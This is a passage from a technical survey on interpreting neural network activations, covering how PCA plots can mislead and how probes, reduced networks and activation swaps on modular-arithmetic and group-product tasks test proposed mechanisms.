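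Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Smooth or slightly shifted signals yield wave-shaped components even when nothing oscillates, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's 2023 paper "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis". A few slow waves capture most of the variance of any smooth signal, so many different datasets share nearly the same components.

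*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a construction with a single bump. Suppose every neuron i responds with the same bump z(t), scaled by $a_i$ and shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t)$$

One component would hold all the variance if the bump did not shift. The shifts add a second component shaped like the bump's slope, which resembles one period of a wave.

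Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, describe how to recognise phantom waves. Each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies hold more variance. On a ring, by contrast, two components share a frequency and hold equal variance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows the difference by placing a Fourier transform beside each PCA plot. In one network, the first two components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle, whereas the first and third, with frequencies 35 and 8, formed a Lissajous curve. On the ring of five, plotting one wave from each frequency can also make distinct classes overlap. With the two cosines as axes, classes 1 and 4 coincide, as do 2 and 3, so the five classes appear as three dots. Checking frequencies and variances separates a ring from an open row, but it can't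 show whether the network uses the ring.

Other controls repeat the analysis on altered data. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron and found that the rotations in the plot remained, so the rotations couldn't depend on how the neurons' responses to each condition were related. *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* generated artificial time series with the same power spectrum as the real ones but random phases, then compared the eigenvalues of the two sets. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* used artificial data that kept the main covariances across time, neurons and conditions but were otherwise as random as possible.

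Controls of this last sort do not work well for the ring of five. PCA uses only the covariance between class means, so any artificial data with the same covariance would reproduce the pentagon exactly. Independent evidence is more useful. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) accepted a turning point in its PCA plot of training only because the loss on a different distribution of inputs showed the same trend.

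### Embedding circles in modular addition

The best-known circles come from networks that add two numbers modulo p. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) studied why such networks sometimes memorise their training examples long before they generalise. Its toy model gives each number a learned embedding, adds the two inputs' embeddings, and passes the sum to a decoder that outputs the answer. When the embeddings are two-dimensional, one can plot them without PCA and colour every point of the plane by the decoder's answer there.

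Kitouni and colleagues reproduce such a map for modular addition. The numbers lie on a circle, and slices of the plane carry the answers. To add two numbers, the network takes the midpoint of their embeddings and returns the label of the slice it falls into. This is much better evidence than the circle alone, because it shows how the rest of the network responds to positions in the plane. It also leads to a specific rule, which is close to what researchers call the Pizza algorithm. (The Clock algorithm uses the same circle differently.)

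For networks with larger embeddings, Kitouni and colleagues choose points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, convert them back to full activations, and run the rest of the network on them. They say the resulting map fully explains the network's solution, but that is an overstatement when other components also carry information.

They also test how well a network performs with only its first k components, as Lampinen and colleagues did. In networks that predict the binding energies of atomic nuclei, relatively few components recover most of the performance. For a ring, passing this test would show that the plotted directions contain what the network needs. But a network that only uses five separate clusters would pass just as well, whatever their order around the circle.

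### Remainders in a predictor of pseudo-random numbers

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from simple random-number generators, in which each number is *a* times the previous one plus *c*, modulo *m*. In one experiment with *m* fixed at 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head could predict sequences with new values of *a* and *c*.

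The first principal component of this network's embeddings separates even numbers from odd ones, and the second and third together group numbers by their remainder modulo 4. Both patterns are waves on the ring of 2,048 numbers. The even-odd wave has Fourier frequency 1,024 and alternates between 1 and −1. Its sine is zero at every number, so it takes up only one component. The modulo-4 wave has frequency 512, repeats every four numbers, and needs two components, one for its cosine and one for its sine.

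Tao and colleagues also tested how the network uses these remainders. In their test sequences, the last k binary digits repeat every 2^k steps, so a network can copy them by looking back 2^k steps. Accuracy did jump at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on. When the researchers masked all but the strongest attention connection, the network could still copy the lowest digits but could no longer copy the higher ones.

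In a harder experiment, the modulus varied and a four-layer network was tested on new moduli. Its embeddings formed a semicircle, with even and odd numbers separated along the second component. Tao and colleagues attribute the gap in the circle to the network's inability to determine which number should coincide with 0 and close it. They may be right, but PCA gives an arc for any sequence of points that changes smoothly without looping back, so the semicircle alone isn't evidence of an incomplete circle. Smoothness doesn't explain the split between even and odd numbers.

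The evidence for individual attention heads is stronger. PCA of their outputs grouped numbers by remainder modulo 14, 4 or 3, depending on the head. Tao and colleagues then replaced a head's output with a single average value and measured accuracy for each digit of the answer:

| Head groups numbers by remainder modulo | Test modulus | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2,352 = 2⁴ · 3 · 7² | Digits for 7 lost; those for 2 and 3 worse but above chance |
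| 4 | 2,048 = 2¹¹ | All digits lost |
| 3 | 1,800 = 2³ · 3² · 5² | Digits for 3 much worse; those for 2 and 5 largely intact |

The row for 2,048 is less informative by itself because all its digits are binary, so general damage would look the same as damage to binary digits alone. But removing the modulo-3 head did little harm at that modulus and even improved some digits at certain positions.

Another head attended to the largest numbers seen so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus. Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output on a sequence with modulus 2,048 with its output from a sequence with modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024, and overwriting other heads never had this effect. These interventions show that the later layers use what the heads supply, but not that the exact positions of the clusters in the plots matter.

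### The order that reveals waves in multiplication

Circular structure can also be present but look like noise. Multiplication of the numbers 1 to 4 modulo 5 is a small example. The powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, after which they repeat, so the base-2 discrete logarithms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1, 3 and 2. Multiplying 3 by 4 is the same as adding their logarithms, 3 and 2, modulo 4, which gives 1, the logarithm of 2. Multiplication is therefore addition on a ring of four if the numbers are placed around it in the order 1, 2, 4, 3.

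*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) applies this to a one-layer transformer that multiplies the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. Earlier studies found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all Fourier frequencies about equally, and Nguyen found the same with the numbers in ordinary order. When the numbers were sorted by their discrete logarithms to base 3, frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 when a few frequencies dominate, rose from 0.071 to 0.579. The principal components of the embeddings look like noise in the ordinary order, but several form clear waves in the new one.

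The task determines the ordering, except for the choice of base. This matters because someone who tried enough orderings could find waves in almost any data. Choosing another valid base renumbers the frequencies but doesn't change how many there are. The circulant argument doesn't explain how many strong frequencies appear, since it allows any number.

Nguyen also found that, in the new order, 496 of the 512 feed-forward hidden units had more than 85 percent of their Fourier energy at a single frequency, while none did in the ordinary order. The pattern appeared for ten prime moduli between 59 and 113, and in about 80 percent of training runs for 113. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal but doesn't explain what happened in the remaining runs. He also doesn't report removing or altering any of the frequencies, so the evidence for his account of how the network multiplies is that it matches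 the measured waves.

If the modulus isn't prime, no single order of the numbers works. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied multiplication modulo 165, where multiples of 3, 5 or 11 have no inverse. They divided the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165, because each class forms a group, and then reordered the numbers within each class. In every class large enough to analyse, a small share of the available frequencies accounted for over 94 percent of the spectral energy. Chen and colleagues then built artificial output scores from such waves. These explained a large fraction of the trained network's scores, which links the waves to its answers more directly than the spectrum of its embeddings does.

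## Different algorithms behind the same picture

If a plot after the last layer shows n clean clusters, one per remainder, the network has computed the sum modulo n, but several algorithms could have produced those clusters. The algorithms differ in what they store at earlier layers and other positions, and in which inputs they get wrong, so these differences can help identify the one the network uses.

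### Three ways to add eight moves

A ring of six serves as an example because 6 has the factors 2 and 3. The string 2 2 1 2 0 2 2 0 contains two stays, one increase and five decreases, so the walk ends at 1 − 5 = −4, which is place 2.

Averaging collects all the moves in one layer. Under uniform attention, the readout position receives a mix of 2/9 stays, 1/9 increases, 5/9 decreases and 1/9 empty token. Increases minus decreases is −4/9, or −4 times the empty token's share. The feed-forward part must then fold the line of differences so that −4 and 2 land on the same point, and longer strings require more folds.

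Pairwise addition treats each move as a remainder: 0 for stay, 1 for increase and 5 for decrease. The string becomes 5 5 1 5 0 5 5 0. Adding neighbours modulo 6 gives 4 0 5 5, then 4 4, then 2. Eight moves take three rounds, and L moves take about log₂ L. This method applies Liu and colleagues' construction for finite-state machines to a ring. The construction works for every such machine because a block of moves maps each starting place to a final place, and applying two of these maps in a row gives another map of the same kind. Attention has to be sharp, since each position needs the contents of one particular other position and not an average, but the feed-forward part only handles sums up to 10, however long the string is.

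The third method splits each remainder modulo 6 into a remainder modulo 2 and a remainder modulo 3. The remainder 5 becomes (1, 2), 1 becomes (1, 1) and 0 becomes (0, 0). In the example, the first entries add up to 6, which is 0 modulo 2, and the second entries add up to 11, which is 2 modulo 3. Place 2 is the only place on the ring that is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. In general, the pair (a, b) stands for place (3a + 4b) mod 6. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that exactly one place matches each pair when the ring's size is the product of two smaller numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. Four, five and nine are not such products, so rings of those sizes can't be split this way.

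Splitting describes how a network stores remainders, not how it gathers the moves, so a network could combine it with either averaging or pairwise addition.

### What each layer holds

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) combines it with pairwise addition and gives every weight matrix explicitly. The network receives T moves followed by the starting place, and the last position gives the answer. Each layer has two attention heads. One attends to its own position, and the other attends to the position 1 step back in the first layer, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, doubling with each layer. The second head can pick out the right position because the position codes are points on a circle, and rotating a code by a fixed angle gives the code of an earlier position. The feed-forward part then adds the two remainders it receives.

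After layer ℓ, each position holds the sum of the last 2^ℓ tokens up to and including itself. For the example string, which starts at place 0, the readout position holds the following:

| After layer | Tokens included | Sum modulo 6 | Split into modulo 2 and modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | last 2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | last 4 | 4 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | last 8 | 3 | (1, 0) |
| 4 | all 9 | 2 | (0, 2) |

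The extra token for the starting place makes a fourth layer necessary. In general the construction needs log₂(T + 1) layers, rounded up.

Plots of the readout position coloured by the final answer would look quite different in the early layers under averaging and pairwise addition. Averaging brings information about all eight moves to that position in the first layer. Pairwise addition gives only three dots after that layer, one for each possible last move, and each dot mixes all six answers. After layer 3 there are six dots, but each still mixes three answers because the first move is missing. The colours separate only after layer 4.

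The algorithms also differ at other positions. With pairwise addition, after layer 2 the position of the fourth move holds the sum of the first four moves, which is 4 in the example. If every position instead averages over the whole string, this position already has information about all eight moves.

The published first-layer plot of the Cycle Navigation network is therefore evidence against pairwise addition, provided it shows the readout position, because two of a string's 20 moves aren't enough to separate the answers. The same conclusion follows without the plot if the network has no position codes, which is very likely. No head could then locate a token's neighbour, and the network would have to work from some average over the kinds of token. It is still unclear whether the network computes a full count or a difference, and how it spreads the reduction modulo 5 over its layers.

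The last layer is less informative. In the split construction, the six clusters form two rows of three, whereas a wave that goes once around the ring would put them on a hexagon. A linear readout can separate the clusters in either arrangement, and a trained network can easily rearrange them in the final layers, so neither shape is enough to identify the method that produced it.

### The cost of each method

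For a ring whose size n has m prime-power factors $N_1, \dots, N_m$, the construction of Tsilivis and colleagues needs vectors with 2m + 2 entries and a feed-forward part with

$$4\sum_{j=1}^{m} N_j + 2m + 4$$

hidden units. On a ring of six, the sum of the factors is 2 + 3 = 5, so the network needs 28 hidden units, against 30 without splitting. The saving is much greater for larger rings with small factors. A ring of 210 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 needs 80 hidden units, and a ring of 211, a prime, needs 850. The general construction of Liu and colleagues has a bound that grows with the square of the number of states.

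The adders also give exact outputs when each remainder has an error of up to 1/16, so small softmax errors do not build up from layer to layer. Averaging lacks this tolerance because neighbouring counts move closer together as the string grows. With pairwise addition, the number of layers limits the string length. Four layers of this construction cover at most 15 moves, and five cover 31. The attention weights also have to grow with the length, since more positions share the same circle.

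These constructions leave open what training finds. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to add 15, 20 or 25 numbers on a ring. Training on the final answer alone failed. They then let the network write out every intermediate place, which it learned easily, and removed these places from the training sequences one at a time. Many networks could afterwards give the answer directly. (The DeepMind network did learn from final answers alone, but its training strings started at length 1, which may have made the task easier.)

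Networks with one layer sometimes succeeded. Repeated pairwise addition needs more than one layer, so those networks must have gathered their inputs all at once. For a fixed number of parameters, making the network wider also helped more than making it deeper.

The networks' mistakes fit this reading. When Tsilivis and colleagues tested the networks on inputs with unusual totals, those that answered directly failed much more often than those that wrote out the steps. Liu and colleagues had seen the same weakness on parity. Tsilivis and colleagues propose that a shallow network fails because it has to reduce the sum of many tokens at once, and training on uniformly random inputs does not teach it to do this reliably. A network that only ever added two remainders at a time would have much less trouble with unusual totals.

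They also found that networks learned to answer directly less often on rings of prime size (11 and 13) than on rings of 14, 15 and 16. Widening the feed-forward part from 256 to 2,048 units did not remove the gap. They conjecture that composite rings are easier because splitting makes the final representation smaller. This can't be the whole explanation, since 16 is a power of 2 and does not split, and the construction needs 70 hidden units for a ring of 16 but only 58 for a ring of 13. A more important reason may be that a network can learn a ring of 16 in stages, first the remainder modulo 2, then modulo 4, then modulo 8, while a ring of prime size has no such intermediate stages.

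### Adding two numbers with the same circle

The best-documented case of different algorithms behind the same picture is modular addition of just two numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, they found strong evidence for a completely understandable algorithm.

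The network turns each number into an angle. For a Fourier frequency k on a ring of p places, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The embeddings supply the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, and the attention and feed-forward parts then combine them:

$$\cos w_k(a+b) = \cos w_k a\,\cos w_k b - \sin w_k a\,\sin w_k b$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b) = \sin w_k a\,\cos w_k b + \cos w_k a\,\sin w_k b$$

The network represents the sum as a position on the circle. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), the last step is to rotate backwards from this position by each candidate answer c, score the candidate by the cosine of the remaining angle, and add up its scores for several frequencies.

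Nanda and colleagues used this account to follow the algorithm through training. The network first memorises its examples, then gradually builds the trigonometric circuit alongside the memorised answers, and finally removes the memorised part. The sudden jump in accuracy on new examples comes from this slow process. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) isolates the circuit's contribution by projecting the output scores onto the waves for the network's key frequencies. It treats this circuit and the memorising one as the only two kinds that matter for the loss.

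In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can generalise in more than one way. They trained two types of one-layer transformer to add numbers a and b modulo 59. Model B was standard, while Model A had constant attention, so its feed-forward part had to work with an average. In both, the leading principal components of the embeddings usually showed the numbers on circles. But Model B used the trigonometric algorithm described above, the Clock, while Model A used the Pizza, which works from the midpoint between the embeddings of a and b.

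That midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum of the two inputs, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, possibly on opposite sides. On a ring of five with k = 1, for example, 1 + 1 and 4 + 3 both equal 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 72 degrees, at distance 1 from the centre, and the midpoint for 4 + 3 lies directly opposite, at 252 degrees and distance 0.81. The feed-forward part has to treat opposite points alike, which takes an absolute value, and ReLU units can compute one easily. The Clock has to multiply its inputs and uses attention to do so.

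For one circle, the score of candidate c is

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w_k(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor weakens the Pizza algorithm's output for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint lies close to the centre, where all the slices meet. On a ring of 59 with k = 1, the factor falls to about 0.03 for numbers 29 places apart.

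### How the measurements told them apart

Zhong and colleagues first measured how the score of an answer changes with the embedding of a and with the embedding of b. If a network uses only the average of the two embeddings, the two gradients should be the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other, so the gradients generally differ. Their average cosine similarity was 99.37 percent for Model A and 33.36 percent for Model B. This rules out the Clock for Model A, but it does not by itself show that the network uses the Pizza, because constant attention already treats the two numbers alike and so nearly guarantees a high similarity.

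The scores of the correct answers are better evidence. They should depend on a − b under the Pizza formula but not under the Clock formula. For each value of the difference, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answers' scores vary among pairs with that difference. They then divided the average of these measurements by the variation over all pairs. The ratio is near 0 if the difference explains all the variation and near 1 if it explains none. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

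They also kept only one circle of embeddings at a time and compared the scores of Model A with both formulas:

| Circle kept, by Fourier frequency | Variance explained by Clock formula | Variance explained by Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Pizza formula is almost exact. The Clock formula describes the wrong steps for this network, yet it still explains three quarters of the variance, which might seem like reasonable support if there were no Pizza formula to compare it with.

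The errors matched as well. With two principal components of the embeddings, Model A got 32.8 percent of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b. With six components, which form three circles, it got 91.4 percent right, because each circle is weak at different values of a − b. Model B reached 100 percent with six components.

A plot of Model A's embeddings also clearly shows three extra circles that contributed little to its answers. On their own, they gave only 16.7 percent accuracy. Numbers that are nearly opposite each other on one of the main circles are close together on one of the extra circles. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early in training to cover the weak pairs and that weight decay later made them unimportant.

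A plot of activations after the feed-forward part could distinguish the two algorithms, at least in the ideal case. On a ring of five, the Clock puts all five pairs with the same sum on one dot, while the Pizza spreads them over three dots on a line out from the centre, at distances of 1, 0.81 and 0.31. The five answers are linearly separable in both cases, so a classifier's perfect accuracy would not show which algorithm produced the activations.

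Both measurements depend on knowing the candidate algorithms in advance. Zhong and colleagues also found networks whose embeddings formed lines or Lissajous-like curves, and networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other.

### Whether Clock and Pizza are really distinct

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder method. A ring of 59 can't be split exactly into smaller rings because 59 is prime, but several frequencies together can approximate such a split.

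The three frequencies in the table show how this might work. When a = b, the Pizza factor is 1, so the correct answer scores 1 on every circle. An answer 20 places away scores 0.99 at frequency 3, because 3 · 20 = 60 is nearly a full turn of 59. It scores 0.86 at frequency 44 but only 0.08 at frequency 17, for a total of 1.94, against 3 for the correct answer. No single circle identifies the sum with much certainty, and the network picks the answer that scores high on all of them, much as remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 together identify one place out of six.

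This seems a fair description of what the two kinds of network have in common. But Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in how they get the position of the sum on each circle. From that difference, one can predict which pairs a Pizza network gets wrong after an experimenter removes some of its circles. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends on the level of detail. Either way, one can't tell from the circles in the embeddings how a network does the addition.

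### What an order-blind network can know

Longer inputs also raise the question of whether a network follows the moves step by step or uses only their counts. Zhang and Li worked out exactly what can be inferred from the counts in a task where the network reads a sequence of group elements and predicts the running product after each one.

The commutator of two group elements $x$ and $y$ is the product $xyx^{-1}y^{-1}$. It equals the identity if $xy = yx$, so it measures how much the order matters. The commutators generate a subgroup, and multiplying this subgroup by each element of the group gives its cosets, which divide the group into sets of equal size. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of at least three elements, an order-blind model can always get a property of the product right if and only if that property is the same for all members of each coset.

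In one direction the argument is short. Once the elements of a class are treated as equal, order no longer matters, so the counts determine the class. For the other direction, take three elements x, y, z and swap the last two. The counts stay the same, so an order-blind model has to give the same output. But

$$xyz = (xzy)\,\big(y^{-1}z^{-1}yz\big)$$

so the two products differ by a commutator. Since x can be anything, the model can never distinguish an element from its product with a commutator. (With only two elements there is no free x, and an order-blind model can sometimes know slightly more.)

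In a cyclic group, every commutator is x + y − x − y = 0, so each class has one member and the counts alone determine the answer. A model can therefore reach perfect accuracy on a cyclic task either by only counting or by tracking every step. Comparing its answers before and after reordering the input doesn't show which method it uses, because the correct answer stays the same.

Zhang and Li trained a four-layer transformer on the ring of eight as a control. It was right 99.26 percent of the time at positions 17 to 100. On A₄, the group of 12 rotations of a regular tetrahedron, the same architecture with a similar number of parameters was right only 24.98 percent of the time. The commutators of A₄ divide it into three classes of four. The network predicted the correct class 99.96 percent of the time but spread its probability almost evenly over the four members.

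The three classes of A₄ combine like positions on a ring of three. Seen from a corner of the tetrahedron, a 120-degree turn one way counts as +1, a 120-degree turn the other way as −1, and a half-turn as 0. Within the harder task, the network was therefore solving a version of Cycle Navigation to find the class and guessing the element within that class. SL(2,3), a group of 24 elements, also reduces to a ring of three, but its classes have eight elements each, and accuracy within the correct class was close to one eighth.

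An order-blind model would behave this way. Zhang and Li show that its best possible accuracy on random inputs approaches one divided by the class size as sequences get longer. In their calculations for ten groups with up to 24 elements, knowing the counts added at most about 0.3 percentage points at length 17. Shuffling the earlier inputs also changed the networks' predictions very little, except at a few early positions where the networks tracked the order. This doesn't prove that the networks ignored order completely, or explain why training produced this behavior. The same architecture may well count on the ring of eight too, but we can't tell from its accuracy.

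Mistakes at the second position show something about how these networks work. The networks have no start token and add no position codes. If the first two elements are the same, attention averages two equal vectors, which gives the same result as the first vector alone. The network must then give the same answer at both positions, although the product has usually changed. On the ring of eight, this explained all the errors at position 2, which occurred in 912 of 8,192 test sequences.

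### Finding and swapping a recurrent state

On A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, commutators generate the whole group, so an order-blind model can do no better than chance on long sequences. The transformer's accuracy stayed at chance. Two types of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, reached about 99 percent, although one LSTM later lost this ability.

During training, all six recurrent networks went through a stage where their accuracy was about one third. They had learned where two of the five objects were, which gives 20 possible combinations and leaves three permutations for each. These 20 classes are also cosets, but they can't be combined like the blocks in pairwise addition, because the classes of a sequence's two halves don't determine the class of the whole. They still suit a network that works one step at a time, because the current class and the next input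 determine the next class. On a ring, a network can also combine any coarser remainder that it can update.

Zhang and Li then averaged the networks' activations for each of the 20 classes and found the directions along which these averages differ most, which amounts to PCA on class means. Capturing the differences took three directions in four of the networks and seven in two LSTMs. In three dimensions, the 20 averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each input rotated them into one another. One kind of input rotated them by 72 degrees, the same angle as a step on a ring of five. Individual activations followed these rotations only roughly.

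To test whether the networks use these directions, the researchers took pairs of sequences in different classes. At position 50, they replaced the first sequence's components along the chosen directions with the second's and left the rest of the network state unchanged. The network then read the remaining 50 inputs of the first sequence. Its predictions followed the second sequence's class in 90.0 to 99.9 percent of cases. When the researchers instead swapped everything in that layer except these directions, the predictions followed the first sequence's class in 89.1 to 99.9 percent of cases.

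In the LSTMs with seven directions, the state consists of a three-dimensional and a four-dimensional part. Swapping only one part transferred the class in about 16 to 21 percent of cases, while swapping both transferred it in more than 99 percent. A plot of either part alone could look orderly and still omit something the network needs.

Zhang and Li also tried directions from two linear classifiers, one trained on raw activations and the other on activations standardised unit by unit. Both predicted the classes accurately. Swapping activations along the first classifier's directions changed the network's predictions as expected, but the second classifier could select low-variance directions, along which swapping had little effect.

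## Tests that connect a plot to a mechanism

Further tests can rule out some of the algorithms that could have produced a plot. The weakest tests only check that the groups of points in the plot are real. The strongest tests change part of an activation while the network runs and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Separation on held-out inputs

Researchers can use nearest-centroid classification to test whether the classes are separated, rather than judging by eye from the colours in the plot. They average each class's activations over one set of inputs, then assign each activation from a new set to the class with the closest average. High accuracy means that each class forms a compact group, which is a stricter condition than linear separability.

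On the triangular grid for eight moves, assigning each string to the nearest class average is a much stricter test than fitting a linear classifier. Every answer has dots on all sides of the grid, so the five class averages nearly coincide at its centre. If the three value vectors are equally far apart, the nearest-average method gets only about 27 percent of the 6,561 strings right, while a linear classifier gets 72 percent. Flattening the grid onto the line of differences u − d raises the method's accuracy to 49 percent. An accuracy of 95 percent after the first layer would therefore rule out a plain average of the value vectors. A low accuracy rules out much less, because the average of a class made of three tight clusters may lie in none of them.

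Shan and colleagues report this accuracy beside their PCA plots of Qwen3-8B, the language model that counted records in a long text. They compared two modes. In one, the model answers at once, and they recorded its activations at the end of each of the ten records. In the other, it first writes a list of the records, and they recorded its activations at the end of each list item. On 100 new activations for each mode, the classifier found the right position in the sequence 46 percent of the time without the list and 98 percent with it, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

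The plots show three components, but the classifier used 16, rescaled to equal variance, so the 98 percent doesn't describe the clusters in the plots. Shan and colleagues also used only correct lists with consecutive numbers, so the activation at the end of item 7 may simply reflect the 7 the model has just written. They acknowledge that numbering and position could contribute to the separation.

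New inputs are a better test if they also differ in something irrelevant to the count. Shan and colleagues trained classifiers to read the final count from prompts about cities, then tested them on prompts about flowers. Without the list, accuracy fell from 67 to 50 percent for Qwen and from 58 to 43 percent for Gemma. With the list, it fell by two percentage points for Qwen and not at all for Gemma. So without the list, some of the separation between counts depended on the topic.

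### Linear probes and unseen count triples

A linear probe can find an answer that nearest-centroid classification misses, because training adapts its weights to the classes. In a small task, however, it may also fit arbitrary labels. An order-blind network produces only 45 distinct points for eight moves, one for each count triple. A linear classifier in 64 dimensions can normally fit any labeling of up to 65 points, so a probe could reach 100 percent accuracy even if the five answers were assigned to the triples at random.

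The experimenter has to test the probe on held-out count triples, not just new strings, because all 6,561 strings share those 45 activations and nearly every new string has an activation that was in the probe's training set. Length 20 suits this test better because it has 231 count triples. A hyperplane can separate half of all two-colourings of 130 points in general position, but fewer than one in a billion of those of 231 points.

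Holding out differences is a harder test. The experimenter trains the probe on strings with u − d from −5 to 5, then tests it on differences from −10 to −6 and from 6 to 10, each of which contains every answer once. If the layer holds only an average, the probe's scores change linearly with the difference. Beyond the training range, the probe then gives one answer for all the positive differences and one for all the negative differences, so it is right for about one difference in five. If the layer already groups strings by remainder, the probe should do nearly as well on the new differences as on the old ones.

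A probe for (u − d) mod 7 is a useful control. If it works as well as the probe for the remainder modulo 5, the layer makes counts available in general and does nothing specific to the ring of five. The experimenter should also repeat both probes on an untrained copy of the network, because the untrained copy produces the triangular grid too.

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is available. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Haiku tracks line length, a linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. Yet the average activations for the different counts follow a curve that twists through about six dimensions, not a straight line.

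A network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Shan and colleagues predicted a record's position in the sequence from the activation at its end, with an R² of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma. Then, on ten three-record prompts that each model had answered correctly, they pushed the last record's activations along a direction fitted in the same way. Gemma's answers never changed. Pushing towards higher counts changed Qwen's answer seven times across two layers, but six of those changes were from 3 down to 2. Random directions also caused undercounting. These results show that a direction can fit well without controlling the answer, though the model may still use the count information, since the intervention changed only one record and the answer may depend on all of them.

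### A reduced network on unfamiliar inputs

If a few directions capture how a network works, the network should behave the same when restricted to those directions, even on inputs unlike those used to find them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this on strings of nested brackets in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their networks had to predict closing brackets of 20 types, which requires tracking the nesting depth. The depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, like u − d but without the reduction modulo 5.

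The transformers had two layers, one attention head per layer, and vectors with 32 entries. Friedman and colleagues trained them on 200,000 bracket strings with at most ten levels of nesting. The first layer attended broadly to the string, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets pointed in opposite directions, much as averaging would require. The second layer then searched for the most recent unmatched bracket.

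Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and found their leading directions by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They then projected the queries and keys onto these directions. With as few as four directions, the network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the reduced network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75 percent of the time. At depths 11 and 12, a version with eight directions failed in many cases that the original got right. Replacing each query and key with the centre of its nearest cluster caused similar losses.

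The reduced network's mistakes suggest that the leading directions captured whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not its exact depth. The network tended to attend to a bracket too early in the string, an even number of positions from the correct one. Distinguishing odd from even depths is usually enough on familiar strings, so a plot of the leading directions could look like a complete explanation.

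Simplifying a network can also make it perform better. When Friedman and colleagues put all of the second layer's attention on the highest-scoring token, the simplified network matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have overestimated the original's performance on deeper nesting.

They found smaller and less regular gaps in four-layer networks they trained on Java functions. They reduced one attention head at a time from 64 directions to 16 and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases that the original network got right. For one head, when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function, the prediction stayed the same in 75 percent of cases on Java and in as few as 61 percent on other programming languages. They found smaller gaps for predictions of spaces and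 Java keywords, and detected no gap for deeper nesting in Java. They suggest that bracket types in real code correlate with other clues nearby.

Friedman and colleagues point out that choosing the directions from more varied inputs might narrow these gaps, but PCA would still be biased against features with little variance. The obvious version of this test for Cycle Navigation is to fit the components on strings of up to 40 moves and run the reduced network on longer ones. The original network makes many mistakes on longer strings, and a faithful reduction has to reproduce them, so a reduced network that answered every string of 500 moves correctly would be a poor description of the original.

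### Swapping part of an activation

A causal intervention can test the plotted components directly. The experimenter swaps them as Zhang and Li swapped the class directions of their recurrent networks, here between a source string and a target string with different answers:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + WW^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

The two columns of W are the plotted directions w₁ and w₂. The network continues from h′ instead of the target's own activation. If it now gives the source's answer, those two components were enough to change the answer.

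The parity example shows why the experimenter also needs the reverse swap, which replaces everything except the plotted components. In that example, the first two components follow the tokens, and the third holds their parity. With 1 0 as the source and 0 0 as the target, swapping the first two components gives the activation (4, 4, 0), and a readout of the third component still outputs "even". Swapping only the third component changes the output to "odd". A weakness of the method is that swaps can create activations that no input produces. The real activation for 1 0 is (4, 4, 1), so (4, 4, 0) never occurred in training, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

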